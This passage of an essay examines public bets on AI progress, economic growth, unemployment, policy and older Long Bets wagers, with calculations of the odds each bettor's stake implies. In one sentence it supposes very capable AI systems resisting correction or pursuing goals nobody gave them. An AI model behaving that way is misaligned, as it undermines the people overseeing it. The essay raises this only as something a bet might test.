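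His expectation of an even mixture by 2029 allows a rough estimate of how much he changed his mind. If each exam had a 50% chance of an A, independently of the others, the chance of at least five As in six would be 7 ÷ 64, or about 11%. Within three months, after the first retest, he gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning "via luck", which put Barnett's chances at 85% to 90%. That change multiplies the odds by about 50 or more, compared with the doubling that Christiano promised for an Olympiad gold. The exams were not independent, since a model that does well on one will probably do well on the rest, but the change is large on any assumption.

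Caplan has not formally lost the bet, which is due to be tested in January 2029. He declined to concede, pointing out that inflation was shrinking what he would owe, and he doesn't appear to have conceded since. But he had won every bet he had settled by 2017, and it is hard to find another in which he rated his chances of winning so low so early.

This is good evidence because a skeptic wrote the questions, marked the answers and stood to win money if the grades were low. Some of his readers doubted that it was evidence of anything important. One noted that the skills AI shows in school overlap little with those people need at work, and another that passing exams has no economic use except to students who want to cheat. Barnett might agree, given how he had defended his own bet.

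### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the technology behind chatbots, argued in 2026 that AI will not kill all humans. On December 30, 2024, he published a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expects rapid progress in AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

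Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, answering questions about a new novel, and learning an unfamiliar video game within hours. Others require professional skills, such as writing legal briefs and newspaper-quality obituaries without making anything up, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. An AI would also have to convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The remaining three tasks are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Brundage can't win with the other seven tasks alone, so AI must manage at least one of these three.

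Brundage needs to be very confident to accept these odds, because he breaks even only if his chance of winning is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus's side is attractive to anyone who puts that chance lower, including people who think AI will probably do all ten tasks. The announcement therefore includes a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, his expected loss would be more than $16,000 if the money were an ordinary stake.

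However, both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so Brundage will be $20,000 poorer in either case. The winner chooses where his own donation goes. Brundage is therefore risking only that choice and some of his reputation as a forecaster. Tabarrok's tax on bullshit is low here, and the bet is evidence of Brundage's confidence mainly because he put his name to a demanding prediction that anyone can look up in 2028.

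A panel of judges will decide the result. They will count a task as solved if AI could do it at reasonable cost (around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work), even if nobody has built the system. This rule helps Brundage. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks.

Marcus is a party to the bet, and his count is hard to reconcile with what AI could do by then. Tabarrok (2026) reported in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had correctly answered 98% of a set of unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, at under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. None of the ten tasks is to solve physics problems, but a system that can do this should be able to follow the plot of a novel. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician whose concerns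 had led Marcus and Brundage to soften the task about proofs, made his own bet in March 2025 that AI would not be able to write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

### Musk doesn't answer

Marcus has had less success getting Elon Musk to bet. Marcus (2022) described an offer to Musk that began at $100,000 and grew to $500,000. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million that it would not, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the sum to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not reply, and neither did his staff when the *Wall Street Journal* asked them about the bet.

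AI Forecast Ledger graded the forecast as a miss. By then Musk had moved the date, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) noted that he had said 2025 the year before. At the end of August 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus again offered a million dollars and reported on September 2 that Musk had not responded.

The usual excuses for refusing a bet hardly apply to Musk, because the bet would pay out within two years, a million dollars is a tiny part of his fortune, and he could ask for escrow. Anyone in his position who thinks an event will "probably" happen should accept even odds on it.

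In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus said that he wouldn't take the bet in Musk's place, because he would lose if the best humans could still do a single piece of intellectual work that AI could not. That suggests that Musk would not stand by the literal meaning of his words, which is roughly what advocates of the betting norm want a challenge to expose. But Musk had little to gain, since winning a million dollars would not change his life and replying would have given a persistent critic a lot of publicity. Accepting would also have proved little if, as Marcus believes, Musk makes these predictions to raise the price of his companies' shares, because the profit from a bold forecast could easily be thousands of times the stake.

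Musk's case also shows that people who bet are not a representative sample of people who make predictions. Skeptics who bet against AI passing particular tests have done badly. Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt conceded, and Caplan expects to lose. But of the five prominent forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad medal came true. The four that failed included Musk's and a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Both results make sense if AI passes well-defined tests sooner than skeptics expect but takes longer than its makers predict to do everything they promise. The errors of either group are not a reason to trust the other group's predictions about extinction.

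### Faster progress and greater danger

After GPT-4 passed his exams, Caplan accepted that he had been badly wrong about AI. Three years later, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he still scoffed at the idea that it would end the world when he announced his bet with Colbourn. There is no contradiction in this. The chance that AI kills everyone by some date is, roughly,

chance that powerful AI exists by then × chance that it kills everyone if it does.

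Bets on capability mainly test how likely people think powerful AI is to arrive by a given date. Suppose two people both think it 30% likely that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. One gives it a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, and the other gives it 1%. Their p(doom) figures for 2030 are 15% and 0.3%, but they have no disagreement about capability milestones to bet on. If rapid progress then persuades both that powerful AI is 90% likely by 2030, the figures become 45% and 0.9%. Both figures have tripled, and the pessimist's is still 50 times the optimist's.

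Forecasters in the 2022 tournament behaved much like this when researchers asked them to assume that cheap, human-level AI was coming. People on the same side of a capability bet can also disagree about the danger. Brundage expects rapid progress but isn't sure it is desirable and wants ways to slow it down, while others expect the same progress and look forward to it. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI risk for years, avoided the question in a bet described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins if AI either multiplies the world's output or wrecks it.

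The two numbers are not completely independent. Christiano expected an early Olympiad gold to raise his probability of a hard takeoff, and an abrupt jump in ability would leave people less time to notice and correct dangerous behavior. Yudkowsky's bit of credit therefore counts slightly in favor of his pessimism. Barnett's experience, however, suggests that the link is weak. By his account, over two years he moved his expected date for AI scoring very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected more than 20 years between the two, during which regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the change.

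A bet that separated pessimists from optimists would have to be about how very capable systems behave, such as whether they resist correction or pursue goals nobody gave them. None of the milestones on these lists concerned such behavior. An AI can win a medal, pass Caplan's midterm and write a prize-winning novel without doing anything either side would regard as evidence that it intends to harm people.

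## Bets on growth, jobs and policy

An AI could pass every exam and still leave the economy much as it was, and some people who are very impressed by AI expect this for years to come. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) wrote that the explosion in AI's abilities was already happening. But they considered growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. Amodei had talked of annual growth of 10% to 15%.

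In their view, double-digit growth needs five things at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, rather than shifting their money to human company, land and other things it can't make cheaper. Firms need customers and a reason to invest. Cyberattacks by AI must not destroy too much. AI also has to speed up research itself. If these conditions were independent, each would have to be about 72% likely for all five to have a 20% chance of occurring together. They probably aren't independent, since an AI that could automate research could also automate a lot of other work, so multiplying the five probabilities would understate the chance of explosive growth.

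Benjamin Moll had bet on the question a month earlier, at odds that imply 20%.

### Fifteen percent in a year

Moll proposed the bet in a post on X on August 14, 2026, and within two days five people had agreed to the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). One side wins if real output per person in the United States grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The agreement consists of three separate bets at the same odds.

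| Expects fast growth | Stake | Does not expect it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The totals are $60,000 and $240,000. American growth is normally about 2% a year. At 15% a year the economy would double in five years, but MacAskill's side needs only one such year. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and total output grows by 15% a year. If the population grew by 0.5% in a year of such growth, output per person would rise by 14.4%, which would not be enough for MacAskill's side to win.

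The stakes are large enough to hurt anyone who is bluffing. If Cohen privately thought the chance was 5%, he would expect to lose $18,750. If Ho privately thought it was 40%, he would expect to lose $50,000. In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Tabarrok recalled his line about bets and bullshit but didn't think it applied to either side. He saw a genuine disagreement and would have sided with Moll.

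The bet seems to have grown since then. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) relayed a description by the economist Arnold Kling in November, in which Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and Robin Hanson was on Moll's.

### What the clauses are for

Moll added a rule that growth counts only from the previous peak. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 80 in a depression and then recovers to 95 within a year. Output has grown by almost 19%, but the country is still poorer than before, and AI may have had nothing to do with the recovery. Under the rule, output in the winning quarter must be at least 15% above the highest level reached in any quarter at least a year earlier.

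Another clause counts only humans as people, because official statistics could one day include AI systems in the population. Without it, if output rose by 40% while statisticians added 100 million AIs to 340 million Americans, output per "person" would rise by only 8%, and MacAskill would lose even though the boom he predicted had happened. The terms don't address a fall in the human population. If a disaster killed 15% of Americans while machines kept total output steady, output per person would rise by almost 18%, and the fast-growth side would win.

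MacAskill's side also wins as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that measures American output, publishes a qualifying figure. If that happens in 2030, Moll and Ho have to pay that year. Early payment matters a great deal to anyone who expects a boom and then a catastrophe, because it gives them some time to use the money. It also means the winners don't have to wait until 2034 while further growth makes their winnings less important to them. Because early estimates can be wrong, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate if a figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%. Later revisions do not reopen the bet.

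All the stakes are in August 2026 dollars and rise with consumer prices. Without this adjustment, a doubling of prices by 2033 would halve the real value of the loser's payment.

If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, while the other four bettors would receive cash. Because of the charity clause, the money would be useful even if MacAskill didn't need it in a boom. The parties chose to rely on their reputations instead of escrow.

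### What a dollar is worth in a boom

The odds imply a probability of 20% only if money is equally useful to the bettors whether or not the boom comes. Let k be the value of an extra dollar in the boom, compared with its value otherwise. By the formula for what a bettor will pay, MacAskill's side should accept if the chance of the boom is at least

1 ÷ (1 + 4k).

Moll's side should accept if the chance is no higher than the same figure, because the dollars they would lose in the boom would also have changed in value.

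| Value of a dollar in the boom | Probability at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 50% |
| A tenth as much | 71% |

If Albanie expects money to be worth half as much to him in a boom, his acceptance suggests that he puts the chance above 33%. The same discount makes Moll's acceptance weaker evidence of skepticism, because he could take his side of the bet while giving explosive growth a 30% chance. Someone who thinks a boom is 25% likely, but expects to need money only half as much if it comes, should refuse MacAskill's side even though the odds look generous.

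One year of rapid growth would have little effect by itself. If every doubling of wealth brings the same gain in satisfaction, a person who becomes 15% richer values an extra dollar about 13% less, which raises the threshold only from 20% to 22%. Someone who owns a lot of AI shares might become several times richer and value the winnings much less. But a boom wouldn't make everyone richer. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A programmer who expected to lose their job in the boom might value a dollar twice as much then, and could sensibly bet on fast growth even if they thought it only 11% likely.

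The value of the money to MacAskill depends on what AI safety charities could do with it. A donation might be especially useful once economic growth has started to accelerate, or it might come too late to help.

In July 2023, Caplan and Barnett had tried to solve the problem of devalued winnings by betting in shares. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan promised Barnett the later value of $2,000 invested that month in the S&P 500 if the world's real output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in any year before 2043. If it doesn't, Barnett owes the later value of $500 invested the same way. The odds again imply a 20% chance of such growth. Caplan explained that if Barnett was right, $2,000 would be trivial by 2043. If a boom raised share prices tenfold, Barnett would receive $20,000. An inflation adjustment would only preserve what $2,000 could buy in 2023, which might matter little to someone who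 had become rich in other ways.

Caplan doubted that anything could grow that fast when people wait a decade for building permits. Moll makes a similar point about bottlenecks. Neither argument bears much on whether a very capable AI would be dangerous. A pessimist who expects a sudden takeover before AI has spread through the economy should refuse MacAskill's side of the growth bet too.

### A normal economy until 2029

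In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer, who considers the excitement about AI a form of mass psychosis, challenged Scott Alexander to bet on a much wider range of economic effects. DeBoer staked $5,000 on the economy staying basically normal for three years. The newsletter post *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes the offer and Alexander's reply. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, all of which must be true on February 14, 2029, for deBoer to win. These are the main ones.

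| Measure | What deBoer counts as normal |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | No more than 18% |
| Real output, compared with February 2026 | Between 30% lower and 35% higher |
| Growth in output per hour | No more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
| S&P 500, compared with February 2026 | Between 60% lower and 225% higher |
| Jobs in professional and business services | Down by no more than 35% |
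| Jobs in any single occupational category | Down by less than 50% |
| Median household income, relative to the mean | Down by no more than 40% |

Many readers thought these limits were absurdly wide. DeBoer replied in a comment under an essay by Kling that he had struggled to find limits that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break. Unemployment had reached 15% during the pandemic only a few years earlier.

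He was less careful with the clause about occupational categories. Official statistics divide jobs into both broad and very narrow groups, and he didn't specify which he meant. If the narrow ones count, deBoer could lose because half of the country's translators had lost their jobs. A Manifold trader complained that Alexander could therefore win without any great disruption, while growth just inside deBoer's limits would count as normal despite being unprecedented. Manifold traders gave the job clause a 71% chance of holding and deBoer a 61% chance of winning overall.

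Alexander declined to make the bet for 2029 but was willing to make it for 2036. He wrote that his median date for AI with general human abilities was in the early 2030s and that such large economic effects might take a few years more. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw the later date as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The two had not agreed on terms when deBoer gave that interview.

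A person's statements before a challenge show whether their response is a retreat or consistent with their opinion. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, so deBoer had some reason to expect him to accept. But Alexander had said at the time that he gave events only about a 20% chance of moving that fast. Someone with that belief should turn down an even-money bet but accept one that risks $1,000 to win $5,000. Asking for those odds would have revealed more about Alexander's beliefs than changing the date.

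Alexander's later forecasts in *My AI Opinions* are consistent with his refusal. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will take less than three years from that point to actually do half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. If the probabilities are spread evenly between his dates and the two stages are independent, there is about a 4% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by February 2029.

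His counter-offer is harder to square with them. The same calculation gives only about 19% for February 2036, and his most likely scenario has AI taking over half of jobs in the late 2030s. Much smaller changes could break one of deBoer's conditions, which would make the later bet more attractive. Keeping the same limits would also make it more attractive, because an economy that grows by 3.1% a year is more than 35% larger after ten years, and shares that rise by 12.6% a year gain more than 225%, as American shares have done in some past decades. DeBoer could therefore lose the 2036 bet through ordinary growth in the economy or share prices, and he would have been right to refuse it until they agreed on new limits.

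A refusal over dates therefore shows only that the person doesn't think the event is likely enough by the earlier date to accept the odds offered. DeBoer's challenge was better suited to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who said the same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. If he meant this, a bet running until 2029 gave him more than a year to spare.

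The date also determines how much the result would settle. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but thought that many or all of deBoer's limits would be breached within six or eight years. So Kling could have bet on deBoer's side while rejecting deBoer's skepticism about AI.

### Three other bets on upheaval

In his bet with Caplan, Holden Karnofsky receives $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, the world's real output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000, so he breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 16.7%. Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years.

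Caplan decides what is plausible, which makes him the judge of his own bet. He has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in outer space for their own purposes. Combining the two outcomes also reduces the problem of money becoming more or less useful, because a dollar would probably be less useful than usual after a boom but more useful after a collapse. However, the stakes are void if either man dies first, so Karnofsky can collect after a catastrophe that halves the world's output only if both men survive it. The bet also doesn't show which of the two outcomes he thinks is more likely.

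Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch have a bet on an AI market crash, and its deadline of December 31, 2026 is close. Ellen needs two of three conditions to be met by then, and all three look out of reach.

| Counts toward a crash | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion | Revenue in 2025 was already several times higher |
| Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million | A company preparing to list at up to $2 trillion earns far more than this |
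| Nvidia sells less than $8.5 billion of data center equipment in a quarter | Nvidia reported about $108 billion for its latest quarter |

According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen thought he had about a one in four chance of winning when they made the bet, and Abramovitch put Ellen's chance at about 4%. By their own estimates, Ellen expected to gain $2,500 and Abramovitch $3,800. Ellen later cut his estimate to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he stood by the agreement. He had also meant the bet as a hedge, since he planned to spend any winnings on organizing communities against the weakened AI companies. Even at one in eight, the bet was still worth making if a dollar would be at least 1.4 times as useful to him after a crash.

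Losing the bet won't refute Ellen's main prediction, which was that a crash would come by 2029, not necessarily by 2026. He thought investors would probably pull out while customers kept paying for their subscriptions, so he expected revenue to hold up. The two men still settled on revenue because they couldn't find a measure of investment or company valuations that they both trusted.

In May 2025, Vasco Grilo and David Manheim, a superforecaster, made a bet on American unemployment. Grilo will pay Manheim $2,000 if the rate averages more than 8% over the twelve months of 2027, and Manheim will pay Grilo $1,000 if it doesn't. Manheim breaks even if his chance of winning is one in three. Unemployment was steady at 4.1% in September 2026, as Zhao reported in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (2026), so it would have to nearly double for Manheim to win.

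Manheim expected AI to take some jobs, but he was also pessimistic about American economic policy, and a recession unrelated to AI could win him the bet. He noted that the money would be worth more to him if he was right. This lowers the probability of winning he needs to accept the bet, whereas the boom in Moll's bet raises it. If a dollar were worth twice as much to him in a slump, he should accept at any probability of winning above 20%.

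### Betting on protection

Simon Lermen, who had argued that prepaid bets make no sense for either side, proposed that pessimists bet that governments will protect people from AI, for example through an American moratorium on new data centers before 2030 or a serious agreement between the United States and China. If the policy is adopted, the pessimist wins and has a better chance of living to spend the money. Otherwise, the pessimist loses money that AI might soon have made useless anyway.

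Suppose someone gives a moratorium a 5% chance and expects money to be worth half as much to them without one. By the same formula as before, the most they should pay for a ticket worth $1 if the moratorium passes is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5),

or about 9.5 cents. Money might be worth half as much because the person sees a 50% chance of extinction without the moratorium and none with it. The table gives the highest price for other levels of fear, if the person always gives the moratorium a 5% chance and would otherwise save the money until the danger had passed.

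| Chance of extinction without a moratorium | Highest price for a $1 ticket |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 cents |
| 10% | 5.5 cents |
| 50% | 9.5 cents |
| 90% | 34 cents |
| 99% | 84 cents |

Lermen thought some accelerationists would have a reason to take the other side. If they expect advanced AI to let them buy galaxies, money should be worth more to them without a moratorium. An accelerationist who also gives the moratorium a 5% chance, but values money twice as much if it fails, would sell the ticket for anything above 2.6 cents. The two could therefore trade at 5 cents even though they agree on how likely the policy is. Lermen pointed out that the pessimist could also bet against someone who doubts the moratorium will pass but has no strong opinion about AI.

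This makes the bet more attractive to pessimists than a wager on extinction, but it doesn't make their beliefs much easier to infer. A person who pays 9 cents may fear AI, or may think a moratorium is 9% likely. At a 10% risk of extinction, the fear adds only half a cent to the price, far less than the usual uncertainty about what Congress will do. Alexander's figures have the same problem. He gives a good agreement between the United States and China a 40% chance, and puts his p(doom) without a pause a few points above 20%. If he assumed a long pause would keep him safe for his lifetime, he should pay about 46 cents for a ticket that someone who gave the same odds but had no fear of AI would value at 40.

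The same effect distorts the market for people who use it to find out how likely a policy is. Frightened traders could push the price of an unlikely moratorium well above its real chance of passing. One participant in the discussion of Lermen's proposal wondered whether someone could combine many such markets to estimate how likely traders think doom is. That would require an independent estimate of each policy's chances and some idea of what else makes money more valuable to the traders when the policy passes.

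Another participant objected that $100 tied up in a bet can't support the campaign for a moratorium until the bet is over, and warned that the bet offers a $100 bounty to anyone who blocks the policy. At long odds, the incentive is much larger. A pessimist who spends $100 on tickets at 5 cents wins $1,900 if the moratorium passes, so the people on the other side are $2,000 better off if they stop it. The pessimist has an equally strong new incentive to get it passed, but was probably campaigning for it already. A few hundred dollars won't attract lobbyists, but a market large enough to provide useful evidence about investors' fears might.

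It isn't clear that pessimists should want to be paid when the policy passes. One reader drew a curve on which money is most valuable if a decent policy passes or narrowly fails, because more work could still make a difference. It is less valuable if the policy solves the problem, and least valuable if there was never any hope. Lermen had been thinking of money for living expenses, which is useful as long as its owner is alive. An activist like Colbourn, who wants money for campaigning, might need it most after a narrow defeat, and in that case would do better to bet against the moratorium.

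## Holding the stakes for decades

Moll's bet on explosive growth could run until the end of 2033, backed only by the bettors' reputations, and Grilo has only Colbourn's promise to repay. Scott Sumner, who doubted that strangers would pay up, wondered in his Econlib post whether he would want to bet $100,000 even with a friend. The risk grows with time, because a bettor can go broke, die or lose touch. If the chance of this is 2% a year, the winner of a 20-year bet has only a 67% chance of collecting.

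Escrow removes most of that risk by having a third party hold both stakes from the start. The blogger Jeff Kaufman compared the options in *Long Term Bets*. He usually agrees a bet and confirms it by email, which he finds by far the easiest. Two people with more money at stake, or less trust, can pay into a joint investment account, though one of them could still cheat or disappear. For bettors who trust each other very little, he suggests the website Long Bets.

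### How Long Bets works

The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit in San Francisco that promotes long-term thinking, has run Long Bets since 2002. IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed'* (2026) describes a new $1,000 bet on Long Bets that three American scientific bodies will not confirm the existence of alien intelligence by the end of 2030.

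Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a person pays $50 to publish a prediction about something at least two years away. They must use their real name and argue why the prediction matters and why it will come true. Anyone can challenge it with an argument of their own. If the two agree on stakes of at least $200 each and the foundation approves, both pay immediately.

Each stake is legally a donation to the foundation. The bettors can deduct it from their taxes immediately, but neither gets the money back, and both stakes go to the charity the winner named. The foundation invests the stakes in its Farsight Fund, keeps half of the growth to pay for the service, and leaves the other half for the winning charity.

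A bet can outlive the people who made it. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive and agree. A winner whose charity has closed can choose another, and if the winner has died too, the foundation picks the closest substitute. Escrow replaces the risk that the loser won't pay with a smaller risk that the foundation holding the money will close. The rules don't cover that case, and Gwern's essay *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* lists it among the risks of using the site. The foundation also admits that it cannot legally guarantee that the winnings will reach the chosen charity.

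All bets on Long Bets are at even odds, because the foundation wants a clear winner and regards odds-making as something for gamblers. Someone who thinks an event is 10% likely can therefore bet only that it won't happen. Even if someone could collect winnings after extinction, Long Bets could not test a figure like Hubinger's.

### The price of locked money

A dollar invested at 5% a year grows to $2.65 in 20 years, so keeping it in an account without interest for that long costs its owner $1.65 in lost growth. If two people each lock up $1,000 this way, they give up about $3,300 in total growth to compete for $2,000. Even a bettor who was certain to win would end up with more money by investing the $1,000 instead.

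Investing the stakes and leaving all the growth in the pot would solve this, since the winner would then collect about $5,300. The bettors still could not use the money in an emergency.

Long Bets falls between these cases because it keeps half of the growth. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (jefftk, 2019), Kaufman imagines betting $1,000 against another $1,000 that talking horses will exist in ten years. At a 7% return, the winning charity would receive about $2,967. If he instead put his $1,000 in a donor-advised fund, which invests money for later gifts to charity, he could give away $1,967. The bet therefore raises more for his charity, on average, only if he is at least 66% sure of winning.

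In general, if each invested dollar grows to G dollars, a pot of two dollars is worth G + 1 after the foundation has taken half of the growth, and the bettor needs a chance of winning of at least

G ÷ (G + 1).

This assumes the foundation takes its half once, at the end. If it takes half of each year's growth, the pot compounds more slowly. The table gives the confidence a bettor needs at a 5% return.

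| Length of bet | Stakes earn nothing | Half of growth taken every year | Half of growth taken at the end | All growth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 81% | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| 20 years | No chance is high enough | 81% | 73% | 50% |
| 30 years | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | 81% | 50% |

Long Bets was built for very long bets, but it is therefore a poor deal for them if a bettor's only aim is to raise money for their own charity. In the comments on *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the programmer who wrote the site's original software replied that people bet there for clarity and accountability, not to increase their donations.

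That is probably right, but it means the stakes do little to deter bluffing. Both bettors have given their money away whatever happens, as Brundage did in his bet with Marcus. If a bettor thinks the opponent's charity does 80% as much good as their own, they lose only $200 of value when $1,000 goes to the opponent's charity instead. The main deterrent is the permanent public record, which matters more to someone with a reputation to protect.

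### A Turing test by 2029

Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the site's first bet in 2002, with $20,000 at stake. Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

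In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam. But he thought a program that had learned from books couldn't pass as human, because people learn most of what they know about being human through their bodies and never write it down. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and brain scans to reveal how human intelligence works. Chatbots have since come much closer to passing by learning mainly from text, the approach Kapor thought would fail, and with little help from brain scans. Kurzweil could therefore win the bet by being right about the date, even though he was largely wrong about the method.

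Their test is much stricter than a casual chat. Each of three judges interviews four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of conversation in a single trial, and a full session has at least three trials. All the candidates may invent a life story. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

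A machine that seemed like a real but slightly odd person could meet the first condition and fail the second. Even a machine that no judge could distinguish from a person would sometimes fail the second condition by chance.

A committee chooses the judges and works out the details. Kapor and Kurzweil, or people they nominate, hold two of its three seats and choose the third member together. If either man is unavailable and has nominated nobody, the foundation appoints someone who shares his views as closely as possible, so the bet can go ahead without him.

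In June 2014, the organizers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that Kurzweil did not claim the money. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript to show how weak the program was and predicted a long period of dubious claims. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Long Bets, wrote in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that Kapor had offered to double, triple or quadruple the stakes. The offer is better evidence of Kapor's confidence than the original bet, because he made it when he already had the publicity.

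The bet is still open in December 2026, and no official session appears to have taken place. In October 2025, forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance on a Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In July 2025, traders gave him a 60% chance on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* AI has improved a lot since then, but the machine still has to hide what it is, including how much it knows, from judges trying to detect it.

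### A million casualties by 2020

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, with $400 at stake.

Rees and Pinker described their disagreement in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker thought that pessimists get too much credit for seeming responsible, that earlier predictions of doom had all proved false, and that very few people have both the desire and the skill to engineer a deadly germ. Rees answered that most of the danger comes from rare extreme events, which a long record of progress can hide. People argue about AI in much the same way. Rees said he fervently hoped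 to lose the bet, and this was easier to believe because the winnings were to go to charity.

The terms, which Ostertag reprints on his blog, specify how to count casualties. The bettors would use the highest figure from several health authorities. Ideally, that figure would include victims who needed hospital treatment and exclude deaths the germ caused only indirectly. The terms do not specify how to establish the cause.

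Covid-19 easily reached the threshold. Ridley (2024), a science writer who knows both men, counted at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021, most experts thought it had come from an animal. Pinker could have claimed victory, but he and Rees agreed by email to wait for better evidence.

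In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that neither he nor Rees had expected the chain of events to be so ambiguous. They eventually borrowed a rule from Metaculus. According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that Covid more likely than not began with a lab leak. Ridley expected the agencies to stay silent whatever the truth was, and one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. No two agencies made the statement, so the matching Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved "no" and Pinker won.

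Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he would give the lab leak a probability of 0.6, and Rees also thought it had become more likely than not. Both men therefore thought Rees's prediction had probably come true, even though Rees was about to lose the bet. Pinker accepted that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

It remains unresolved. Weeks after the deadline, the CIA favored a laboratory origin, but with low confidence (Fortune, 2025). The agency isn't a public health agency, so an earlier announcement would not have helped Rees. Members of an expert group that advised the World Health Organization wrote in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they could not be certain.

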